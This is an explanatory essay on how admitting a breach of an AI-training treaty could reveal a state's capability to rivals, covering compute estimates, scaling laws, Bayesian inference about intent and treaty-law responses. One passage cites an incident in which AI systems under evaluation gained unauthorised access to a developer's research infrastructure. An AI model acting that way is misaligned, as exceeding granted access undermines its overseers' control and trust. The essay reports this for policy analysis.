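# Why admitting a breach of an AI treaty can reveal a state's capability to its rivals

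## What a state would be admitting, and why a treaty wants to hear it

A treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to keep the development or use of AI systems below an agreed level, much as arms control treaties cap the number of missiles or the size of nuclear tests. Researchers have drafted several since 2023. They mainly worry that far more capable systems could escape human control or help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and that no country will hold back unless others do too.

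Someone would eventually breach such a treaty, and the government on whose territory it happened would often be the first to know. An admission is a state's own report that it, or a developer under its jurisdiction, has exceeded a treaty limit. The bodies that run treaties have good reasons to want admissions and to get them early. But rivals would read them too. A rival is another state that competes in AI and could gain from what an admission reveals. For example, a government that reports a model too large for the treaty also reveals that somebody in the country knows how to build one.

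No treaty of this kind is in force. The September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two months later, United Nations talks on AI weapons produced a plan for more talks but no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Anyone studying what would follow an admission under an AI limit therefore has to rely on draft treaties, comparisons with other treaties, and models.

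### Three things a treaty could limit

The most detailed treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote definitions, articles and thresholds for a coalition led by the United States and China. They say the political will for it does not yet exist. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, sets the same ceilings on training but has a new international agency administer them.

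Limits on computing hardware are the easiest to picture. Under the 2025 draft, a state must keep every AI chip cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. (The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The state must also give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. A state might breach these rules by leaving a hall full of chips off the register, or by moving a truckload between sites without the required 14 days' notice.

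A limit on training applies to the computation that chips perform, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, distinguishes this total from processing speed, which is a property of the hardware and is counted in FLOP per second. The limits on training and on undeclared clusters support each other. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s, the largest undeclared cluster permitted, need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a run of 10^24 would occupy them for about two years.

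The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer may train only after its government has reported the run in advance and inspectors from both the United States and China have approved it in writing. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. Models that already existed when the agreement began have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, because dozens of them are already over the 10^24 limit and many can be downloaded by anyone. A breach of the training rules could therefore be a run above 10^24, an unreported run between 10^22 and 10^24, or too much further training of an older model.

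Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict that before training, so they use the number of training operations as a proxy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also takes a cap on training compute as the working assumption, but warns that models would keep getting better under the cap because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms.

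A deployment limit applies once a model exists and people want to use it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test whether a powerful model could help make weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. A company breaches that rule by skipping the tests, or by releasing the model widely without dealing with such risks. The 2025 draft bans the deployment of superintelligence but otherwise concentrates on training, because controls on everyday use would be more invasive. Such controls would also be harder to check by counting chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, treats serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research as three uses of the same hardware, so an inspector who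 has counted every chip in a building still has to find out which of these the chips are being used for.

### Why treaties ask for admissions

Both versions of the draft require a state that discovers an over-limit run to report it, and to halt the run if it is still going. The report goes to the technical body in the later version and to the agency in the earlier one.

Much of the reason for reporting quickly is that the training run can still be halted. Stopping a run slightly over the limit prevents the large model from being created. Once training has finished, the government has a file that someone can copy and use, and Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

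Delay also shortens the time other states have to respond. In Gan's model, both countries pause but keep installing chips, so a country that secretly resumes work can advance faster the later it does so. The trailing country needs 12 months to catch the paused leader if it resumes at the start of the pause, and 5.74 months if it resumes two years in. Gan chose the inputs behind these figures for a scenario, but it is hard to dispute that catching up takes less time later in the pause, as long as data centres keep growing during it.

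An admission can also help other governments tell an accident from cheating. Honest mistakes are easy to imagine under the 2025 draft. Its definition of a training run includes large searches over training settings, which a laboratory might not think to add to its total. The draft also counts low-precision arithmetic by whichever of two methods gives the higher figure, so a laboratory that used the other method could undercount. Yet the draft presumes that any unauthorised development over the limits is aimed at superintelligence. A government that comes forward before anyone has accused it has some evidence against that presumption, though a cheat who expected to be caught might come forward too.

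Without admissions, other states have to find breaches themselves, and they are not well equipped to do it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues expect that, until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around devices built into or attached to chips. For now, states have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. A state can gather intelligence alone, but this is adversarial, and third parties have trouble checking what it finds. A government that learns of a secret training run from a spy may not want to show the proof. Under the earlier draft, each inspection on suspicion needs a majority vote of an executive council, and a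 state need accept no more than 20 a year.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of computing power and searching for undeclared ones. The search is the part that calls for spying. Once a state admits to a training run, that run becomes a declared use, and inspectors at least know which building to visit.

### Admitting inability and admitting strength

States already make such admissions under some treaties. The best-known procedure is that of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), a state may report itself if it has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but finds that it cannot meet all of them, and it explains what it believes caused the problem. A committee of ten states then looks for an amicable solution, and the parties may decide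 on measures, including assistance.

Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine were the first to use this route. In 1995 they gave notice that they would miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending nearly all consumption of the most harmful chemicals, and asked for five more years. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes a committee focused on solving problems rather than assigning blame. It asked Belarus, Russia and Ukraine for plans to return to compliance, and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, made its money conditional on approval of those plans. Given that money, Victor doubts that any of the five countries acted entirely voluntarily. Russia was the only major producer of chlorofluorocarbons in the former Soviet Union, and the other parties restricted its exports over its objection.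 Russia therefore lost some trade as a result of its admission, but other governments learned nothing from it that they could use against Russia's security.

In a more recent case, the Ozone Secretariat's *ImpCom75 recommendations* put North Korea's annual consumption of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, another group of ozone-depleting chemicals, at 51.43 tonnes, weighted by the damage they do. North Korea had promised to consume no more than 50.7. The committee complained that it had sent neither an explanation nor a revised plan. Here too, a rival would be very unlikely to read the extra 0.73 tonnes as a sign of hidden power.

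The ozone treaty and an AI treaty both set ceilings, but going over the ceiling looks like weakness under the first and strength under the second. A country gets under an ozone ceiling by replacing equipment and rebuilding factories, which a country short of money or organisation fails to do. Staying under a ceiling on AI training takes no engineering, whereas going over it takes a large stock of chips, the electricity to run them, and people who can complete a large training run. A state that admits to going over the ceiling therefore reveals that it has all of these.

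A closer parallel is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps. It limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A government that admitted to a test of twice that size would also have revealed that it had a device that worked. The AI case faces a broader problem in arms control, the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that proves compliance can also give the other side a military advantage.

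The exception is when a private company trains an oversized model without the government's knowledge. The 2025 draft makes each state answerable for every entity in its jurisdiction, so the company's breach is still the state's breach, but admitting it resembles the ozone kind of admission. Staying under the limit in this case required the state to supervise an industry, and it fell short, so it is admitting weak control. But the model and the engineers who trained it are still in the country, so a rival could believe the whole story and still worry about what the government will do with the model now that it has found it.

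### States A and B

Suppose two rival states, A and B, have accepted the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Some years later, officials in A discover that a laboratory on A's territory has trained a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. B does not know about the run. If B learned of it, B would have to guess whether the laboratory is private and whether anyone in A's government approved the run.

The number is realistic. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so A's laboratory has done nothing remarkable by that year's standards. But they also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a model trained with the same amount of computation several years later could be much stronger. Rivals may also be close together already, since Finke puts the American lead over China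 at around seven months.

A now has to decide how much to say. It could stop after any of these statements, which run roughly from the least revealing to the most:

1. A breach of the treaty occurred on A's territory.
2. The breach was an over-limit training run, with no hidden chips and no untested release.
3. The run used 4 × 10^24 FLOP or, more vaguely, less than ten times the limit.
4. A named laboratory carried it out, on the orders of named people, and A has since locked the model away.
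5. The run took place between certain dates, in a certain building, on a certain number of chips.
6. The finished model reaches certain scores on certain tests.
7. Here are the training code, the training data and the model itself.

The draft does not specify how many of these statements A must make. The paragraph on discovered runs requires only that A "report this training run". But for a planned run above 10^22 FLOP, the report must include all the code, all the data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and the technical body can also ask for copies of the model. If officials applied the same standard to a discovered run, A would have to make every statement through the seventh, and the draft's rules for sharing information would determine how much of that reached B.

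The first statement does the minimum the duty requires and is nearly useless to the technical body, which cannot tell from it whether the danger is over. The fourth helps show whether the breach was an accident or cheating. Inspectors would need the fifth to check the state's account against the chip register, and the sixth to judge how dangerous the model is. B would also like to have the fifth and sixth.

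## How a rival turns an admission into an estimate of capability

If A stops after the third statement, B has a single figure, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, without a chip count, dates or test scores. B's analysts can still use it to estimate what hardware A used and how good the model is, and anything more that A tells them will narrow those estimates.

### From operations to chips

The training compute of a run is the product of three quantities:

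C = k × r × t

C is the total number of operations, k is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. The useful rate is lower than the manufacturer's rated speed because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. A reasonable figure for an H100 is 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, 4 × 10^24 FLOP takes 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 116,000 chip-days. A's laboratory could have used about 1,160 chips for 100 days or about 3,900 chips for 30 days. Once B learns either the number of chips or the length of the run, it can calculate the other.

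B has to guess the useful rate, and reasonable guesses differ. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about a week, which implies a rate near 10^15 operations per second per chip. At that rate, A's run takes only 46,000 chip-days, or about 460 chips for 100 days. The true rate depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on how busy the engineers keep the chips. Baker and colleagues list estimating chip utilisation and power draw for a given workload among the problems that verification research still has to solve, so B should not expect to determine the rate precisely from outside.

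Even the lower figure is far above the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep off the register. If B believes A's statement that no hidden chips were involved, then several hundred declared chips ran forbidden work for months before anyone reported it. At the 2025 price, 1,160 H100s cost about $36 million, which many private companies could pay, so B cannot tell from the number of chips whether A's government was behind the run. The run is also small by the standards of the verification literature. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee the use of thousands of chips over several months.

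A vaguer admission widens the range but doesn't hide much. "Less than ten times the limit" means between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, or about 290 to 2,900 chips running for 100 days at the first rate.

With a hardware breach, the same formula gives a ceiling. Suppose A admits that it left 2,000 H100-equivalents off the register for a year. B knows k and t, so it can calculate that the chips could have performed up to 2.5 × 10^25 useful operations, or 25 times the training limit. They may have done much less, since some could have sat idle and others could have been used to serve customers. A may add that nobody trained anything on them, but B cannot confirm that from the chip count.

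### From compute to model quality

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Researchers measure how well it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this measure, called the loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better. At a loss of 0.91, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 40%, and at 0.76, about 47%.

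Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict the loss from the size of the run. The usual form is

L = E + a/N^α + b/M^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and M is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the run became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, a, b, α and β from experiments. Training takes roughly 6 × N × M operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. With the best choice, the formula reduces to

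L = E + g/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

and g is another constant. The best-known version is the 2022 "Chinchilla" fit by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so that γ is about 0.154. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data, found that the published constants fitted it poorly, and estimated α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which puts γ at about 0.178.

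Under the corrected fit, quadrupling the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss, g/C^γ, by 4^−0.178, or 0.78. The predicted loss falls from 1.96 at the treaty limit to 1.93 for A's run. With the 2022 constants, it falls from 1.91 to 1.87. Both calculations extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, but both give a reduction of only about 2%.

Even small changes in loss can go with large changes in ability. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's measurements, in which GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI measured these losses on its own text, so they aren't comparable to the 1.93 above.

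B can also express the extra compute as time. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, exceeding the limit fourfold has the same effect as about 15 months of better methods. The date of the run can matter more than the size of the breach. DeepSeek-R1, which B can download, shows what was possible with 4 × 10^24 FLOP in January 2025. Four years later, the same compute would achieve as much as about 3 × 10^26 FLOP with early-2025 methods.

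Neither fit describes the methods of today's leading laboratories. OpenAI has published newer data, but its chart plots them by date, and Raschka wrote that he would love to see training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead. Under a treaty that limits compute, an admission would reveal the training FLOP for one model.

### What outsiders learned from thirteen losses

The response to the OpenAI chart shows how much readers can learn from a few figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's pretraining losses because he wants laboratories to use them in setting shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged the safety case more urgent.

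The chart covered 13 models. Two days later, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

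Others used the chart to learn about OpenAI's methods. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that pretraining had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models had become much better, so nearly all of the progress must have come from work done after pretraining. A blogger could tell which part of OpenAI's research had produced the gains, even though the company had released no code, data or model weights with the chart.

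On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. 机器之心 noticed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that three points on the curve represented unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. In the accompanying capability scores, the November model was well ahead of the best Claude model available to customers.

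Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Similarly, if state A reported only the loss of its over-limit model, state B could learn little from it without A's test text. A series of losses, or one loss and the test text, would be much more useful to B.

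### From compute and test scores to efficiency

Suppose A then makes the sixth statement, which gives the model's scores. B knows how much compute its own models took to train, and the one with the same scores took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A's laboratory needed a tenth of that, so its methods appear to be ten times as efficient. If efficiency improves threefold each year, this is a lead of about two years.

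A would often mind revealing this secret more than any fact about its hardware, because B probably knows a good deal about A's chips already, from trade figures and perhaps from the treaty's register. A better method also carries over to every later run. The treaty raises the value of a better method, because two states that obey the same cap of 10^24 FLOP can get ahead of each other only by using those operations better. Finke warns about this kind of progress under a cap. An admission that gives both compute and scores shows B which state is ahead in the competition that the treaty still allows.

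Something like this happened in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心, he said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. Anyone can pay to use these models, so outsiders already knew how well they performed and lacked only the compute figure. An analyst who had assumed 5 × 10^26 FLOP for one of the models below that level would have to conclude that Anthropic's methods were at least five times as efficient as they had seemed. The remark lowered outsiders' estimate of the hardware behind each model and raised their estimate of the company's skill.

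The ratio shows B that a tenfold gain is possible, which may be enough to justify a search, but it does not reveal the method. Published research would give B some idea where to start. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports on small models trained from combinations of the public training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were measured at 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the treaty limit, mostly with fairly easy multiple-choice questions, so the split could be quite different in a large run. If it is similar, B's researchers should first try to find out what data A's laboratory used. The seventh statement would make that unnecessary, because it includes the code and the data.

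### From a release to what the system can do

With a deployment breach, B may be able to skip the calculations. If a company in A has put an untested model on the open market, B's analysts can buy access and run their own tests, so the admission mainly helps them choose which of many models to examine. If the only users are a ministry or a few selected customers, the admission could be B's first sign that the model exists. And if A explains that the model would have failed a test of whether it helps with biological weapons, A has described a dangerous capability.

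Rivals can learn a lot from a disclosure that contains no technical detail. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods. Rivals still learned that the weaknesses exist and that current AI can find them. They also learned that each company had made its discovery separately, which suggests that a third laboratory with similar models could do the same.

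The reassurances narrowed the search further. The companies said that the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, as Bloomingbit relayed in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). These statements calmed the public, but a rival's cryptographers could also learn from them where they need not look. A state that admits to a breach would face the same pressure to reassure people, and its reassurances would help rivals in the same way.

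The other case is an incident report. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to OpenAI's brief account of a breach of its own research infrastructure on 19 July 2026, during evaluations called ExploitGym. The account concerns the use of "peers' work" to gain unauthorised access. A rival can infer that the systems OpenAI was testing in July were able to gain such access. It is harder to judge how capable they were without knowing how many attempts they had and how well OpenAI had defended the systems they entered. An admission about an unsafe deployment would leave B with similar gaps unless A also described the conditions.

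### Where the chain from compute to capability breaks

Everything B calculated from the 4 × 10^24 figure depends on a link between training compute and ability, and the link has become weaker. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The resulting gaps are large. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces these figures from his article, with ability measured on a capability index:

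| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. Ranking the models by loss would put the strongest one second. A's total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP may well include some reinforcement learning, but the scaling law covers only pretraining, and A has not told B how much of the total went to each.

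Capability can rise even when pretraining compute falls. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although following the pattern of OpenAI's earlier releases would have required about 10^27 FLOP.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how far the link between loss and capability has weakened. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall. The line fits well (R² = 0.90), so loss is still a useful guide to capability. But Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies'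 closed models, which would matter most for a treaty. Another reason for caution is Techkoll's report that two capability indices show no speed-up to match the sudden improvement in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026.

What A's model can do also depends partly on how many chips A can spare to run it, so B would need to know that as well as the training total. A model can do better on a hard problem if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning, which takes more computation at run time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count this among the techniques behind the particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on several measures at about the time when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation at run time. It found no speed-up on another measure, which came from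 a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

These omissions mostly lead B to underestimate the model if it reasons from pretraining compute alone. Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, can lead B to overestimate A's methods, because the compute that went into the stronger model need not appear in the new model's total. If A's laboratory had trained on the outputs of a foreign system, its 4 × 10^24 FLOP would look like a tenfold advance in efficiency when the gain had in fact come from the foreign developer's work. B could confirm this only from the training data or a good source inside the laboratory.

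### Subtracting what the rival already knew

The disclosure cost, written D, is the strategic loss a state suffers because a rival learns the content of its admission, apart from any penalty under the treaty. A suffers this loss only if the admission changes what B believes, so to estimate D, A has to compare what B believes before the admission with what B will believe after it.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let H be the hypothesis that A's methods are ten times as efficient as B's, and let x be the compute and test scores that A reports. Then

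P(H | x) / P(not H | x) = P(H) / P(not H) × P(x | H) / P(x | not H)

The odds of H after the admission equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the admission is if H is true than if H is false. Suppose it is nine times likelier. If B had given H a probability of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1 and the probability rises to 50%, a gain of 40 percentage points. If B had already given H a probability of 90%, perhaps because it has a spy in the laboratory, the probability rises to about 99%, a gain of about nine points.

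If B thinks distillation is common, good scores from little compute are weaker evidence of skill. With a likelihood ratio of three instead of nine, the report would raise B's belief from 10% to only 25%.

The argument over METR's chart was about how much readers already knew. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) objected that the sudden improvement in OpenAI's loss matched what was already public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once, and people in the field widely believed that the company had failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before. For a reader who knew all this, the sevenfold speed-up mostly measured a change they already knew about. A well-informed rival would be such a reader, so A should not judge D by how surprised journalists are.

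Prior knowledge can also make a small detail more revealing. gw used the labels on OpenAI's chart to guess that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and compared this with outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. A METR chart identified some of Anthropic's models only by number, but two of them had the same dates as public models, so dprkay took them to be different versions of those models. If A gave only the dates of its over-limit run, B could likewise match them against hiring, chip deliveries or a sudden improvement in a product, and perhaps identify the laboratory that A had meant to protect.

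Sometimes the update favours A. If B had suspected a secret run of 10^26 FLOP, a believable admission of 4 × 10^24 would lower its estimate of A's strength, and D could be negative. The new estimate harms A only if it changes what B does. But A has to word its admission before it knows how B will update or respond. Its officials can estimate what the figures would reveal to someone with no other information, but D depends on what B's intelligence services already know, which B has good reason to keep secret.

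## What an admission says about intent, and how rivals may respond

B's analysts may have a fair idea of what A's model can do and still not know why it exists. The laboratory may have miscounted its operations, a company may have deliberately exceeded the limit and hidden this from the government, or the government may have ordered the run to find out how B would react. In each case, A would have the same model, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and could describe what happened in the same words.

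### Accident, weak control or a test of the limit

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that the run was an accident, a 30% chance that it resulted from A's weak control of a company, and a 40% chance that A was deliberately testing the limit. A then announces that the run was an accident. A government that had made an honest mistake would announce this, but so would one that had ordered the run and wanted to avoid the consequences. If the announcement is equally likely in all three cases, then by Bayes' rule B's probabilities should stay the same.

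An offer to surrender the model is better evidence. Suppose the probability that A would offer to let inspectors take the model and watch the laboratory erase its copies is 90% after an accident, 80% after a company's breach, and 20% if the government had ordered the run. Once A makes the offer, B's estimate of the probability of a deliberate test falls from 40% to about 14%. The offer persuades B because a cheating government wanted the model and would lose much more by surrendering it than an honest one would. But a cheat with a hidden copy loses little by handing over the others. If hidden copies make a cheating government 70% likely to make the offer, B's estimate falls only to about 35%.

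B can infer more about intent from a large breach than from a small one. An honest mistake could plausibly throw off a laboratory's count by a factor of two, perhaps even four, but it is hard to see how anyone could miscount by a factor of a hundred. A small breach doesn't prove innocence, though, since a government that wanted to test B's reaction would probably start small.

Repeated breaches are harder to explain as accidents than a single breach is. Suppose a careful government has an accidental breach in one year out of ten, and a government that is testing the limit has a breach every other year. A breach in one year favours deliberate testing by five to one, and breaches in two successive years favour it by 25 to one if the accidents are independent. They may not be independent, because a country with a badly supervised industry could have several breaches without its government wanting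 any of them. A second admission therefore mostly rules out bad luck, but poor supervision remains a possible explanation.

B would also look at the timing of the admission. If A reports the run while it is still going and halts it, A gives up the chance to have the finished model. A may have expected to be caught if it reports the run a week after B has asked to inspect the building. B would also want to know who ordered the run, who paid for it, and who has used the model since. Blaming a company is convenient for any government, but that explanation isn't credible if a ministry was using the model for months before the admission. A can support its account with payment records and internal messages, though these will probably also contain technical details that A would rather keep secret.

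### What B can do

B's simplest response is to match the breach by letting one of its own laboratories train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. This would restore the balance between the two states, but the treaty would then have two violators, and a third state may want a model of the same size.

B may prefer a legal response. Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. That definition has no test of size or motive, so even a run that exceeded the limit by accident could qualify. A's admission also gives B evidence it can use openly, which a spy's report might not.

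Article 60 is stricter when a treaty has many parties. The others can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, either in their relations with A or among all the parties. But a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty towards A on its own. Any state may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because a state that goes on disarming while another rearms is in danger, and a cap on AI training seems to carry much the same risk. B would therefore have a good case for acting alone. The convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. B would surely plead urgency, because a whole training run can take 100 days.

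A treaty can replace these rules with its own. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It commits states to a dispute-resolution process meant to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions", its term for measures against violators. Such a process could give A time to explain itself before B did anything hard to reverse.

B could also respond in secret, by spying on A. If the admission names the laboratory, B's spies will know where to look. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. Stealing A's training method would be harder to detect than matching the breach, and B could use the method without exceeding the limit itself.

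Sabotage becomes more likely if B thinks A is close to a decisive capability. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the race to superintelligence, argues that states may see a rival's advances as threats to their existence and intervene militarily. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model of nuclear programmes by Bas and Coe, in which the estimated time until a weapon is ready predicts preventive war better than the existence of a programme does. If A admits to a half-finished run and does not halt it, B knows it would have to act before the run ends, and may know where to strike. An attack on the data centre would achieve much less after the run is over, when copies of the model may be in several places.

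B's remaining option is restraint, which means accepting the explanation for now, asking for closer supervision of A's laboratories, and keeping its own runs under the limit. Its appeal depends on whether A has really stopped, and on how many other states would start breaking the limit if B made a public issue of the breach.

### How publicity can spread violations

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that exposing treaty violations can lead to more of them, although people usually assume that exposure strengthens a treaty by letting other states punish the violator and by reassuring those that comply. The first mechanism is pessimism, in which a state that learns how often others break a rule expects less disapproval if it does the same. The second is threat, in which a state that learns of a violation dangerous to itself may break the rule in self-defence.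 A violation anywhere in the world can cause pessimism, but the threat mechanism requires a violator that the state has reason to fear.

Their formal model has three players: state A, state B and an enforcer, which is a well-informed state that wants the rule to survive. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance gives A a large or small benefit from breaking the rule, and A decides whether to break it.
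2. The enforcer sees what A did, but B does not.
3. If A has broken the rule, chance determines how severely the enforcer can punish A.
4. The enforcer either publishes its evidence or hides it at a small cost.
5. If the enforcer publishes, A can return to compliance and escape punishment, or persist and suffer it.
6. B decides whether to break the rule as well.

B wants others to comply, but if A has the forbidden weapon, B is safer with one too. Carnegie and Carson work backwards from B's choice and find that the enforcer should publish the violation if publicity will make A stop, or if B would obey the rule whatever A did. The enforcer should hide the violation only when A will persist and learning of it would lead B to break the rule.

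They tested this on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes, using declassified American documents, with the United States as the enforcer. The United States hid what it knew about the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, and publicised the other eight. In all five hidden cases, American officials thought the state was unlikely to stop and that other states might follow it.

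Israel is the clearest case. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a bomb and that no pressure would make it give the bomb up. American officials feared that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection or build their own weapons, and that countries farther away would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret.

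The United States expected pressure to work on South Korea. It gave the country $225 million a year in military aid and guaranteed its security, and it threatened to cut back both. South Korea suspended its weapons programme in December 1976. Brazil seemed as unlikely to yield as Israel, but its neighbour Argentina didn't see it as a serious nuclear threat, so the United States had less to fear from publicity. American pressure irritated Brazil and Argentina so much that they started to cooperate on nuclear technology.

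All 13 cases fit the theory, although Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that other motives could also explain the secrecy about Pakistan. They consider whether the United States was simply protecting its friends, but point out that Iraq and India were not allies. The documents are good evidence of what officials feared, but they cannot show how many states would have built weapons if the United States had exposed Israel in 1969. "Publicity" is also a broad category that includes telling other governments in private. With South Korea, the United States relied on authorised leaks to newspapers and quiet talks with nuclear suppliers.

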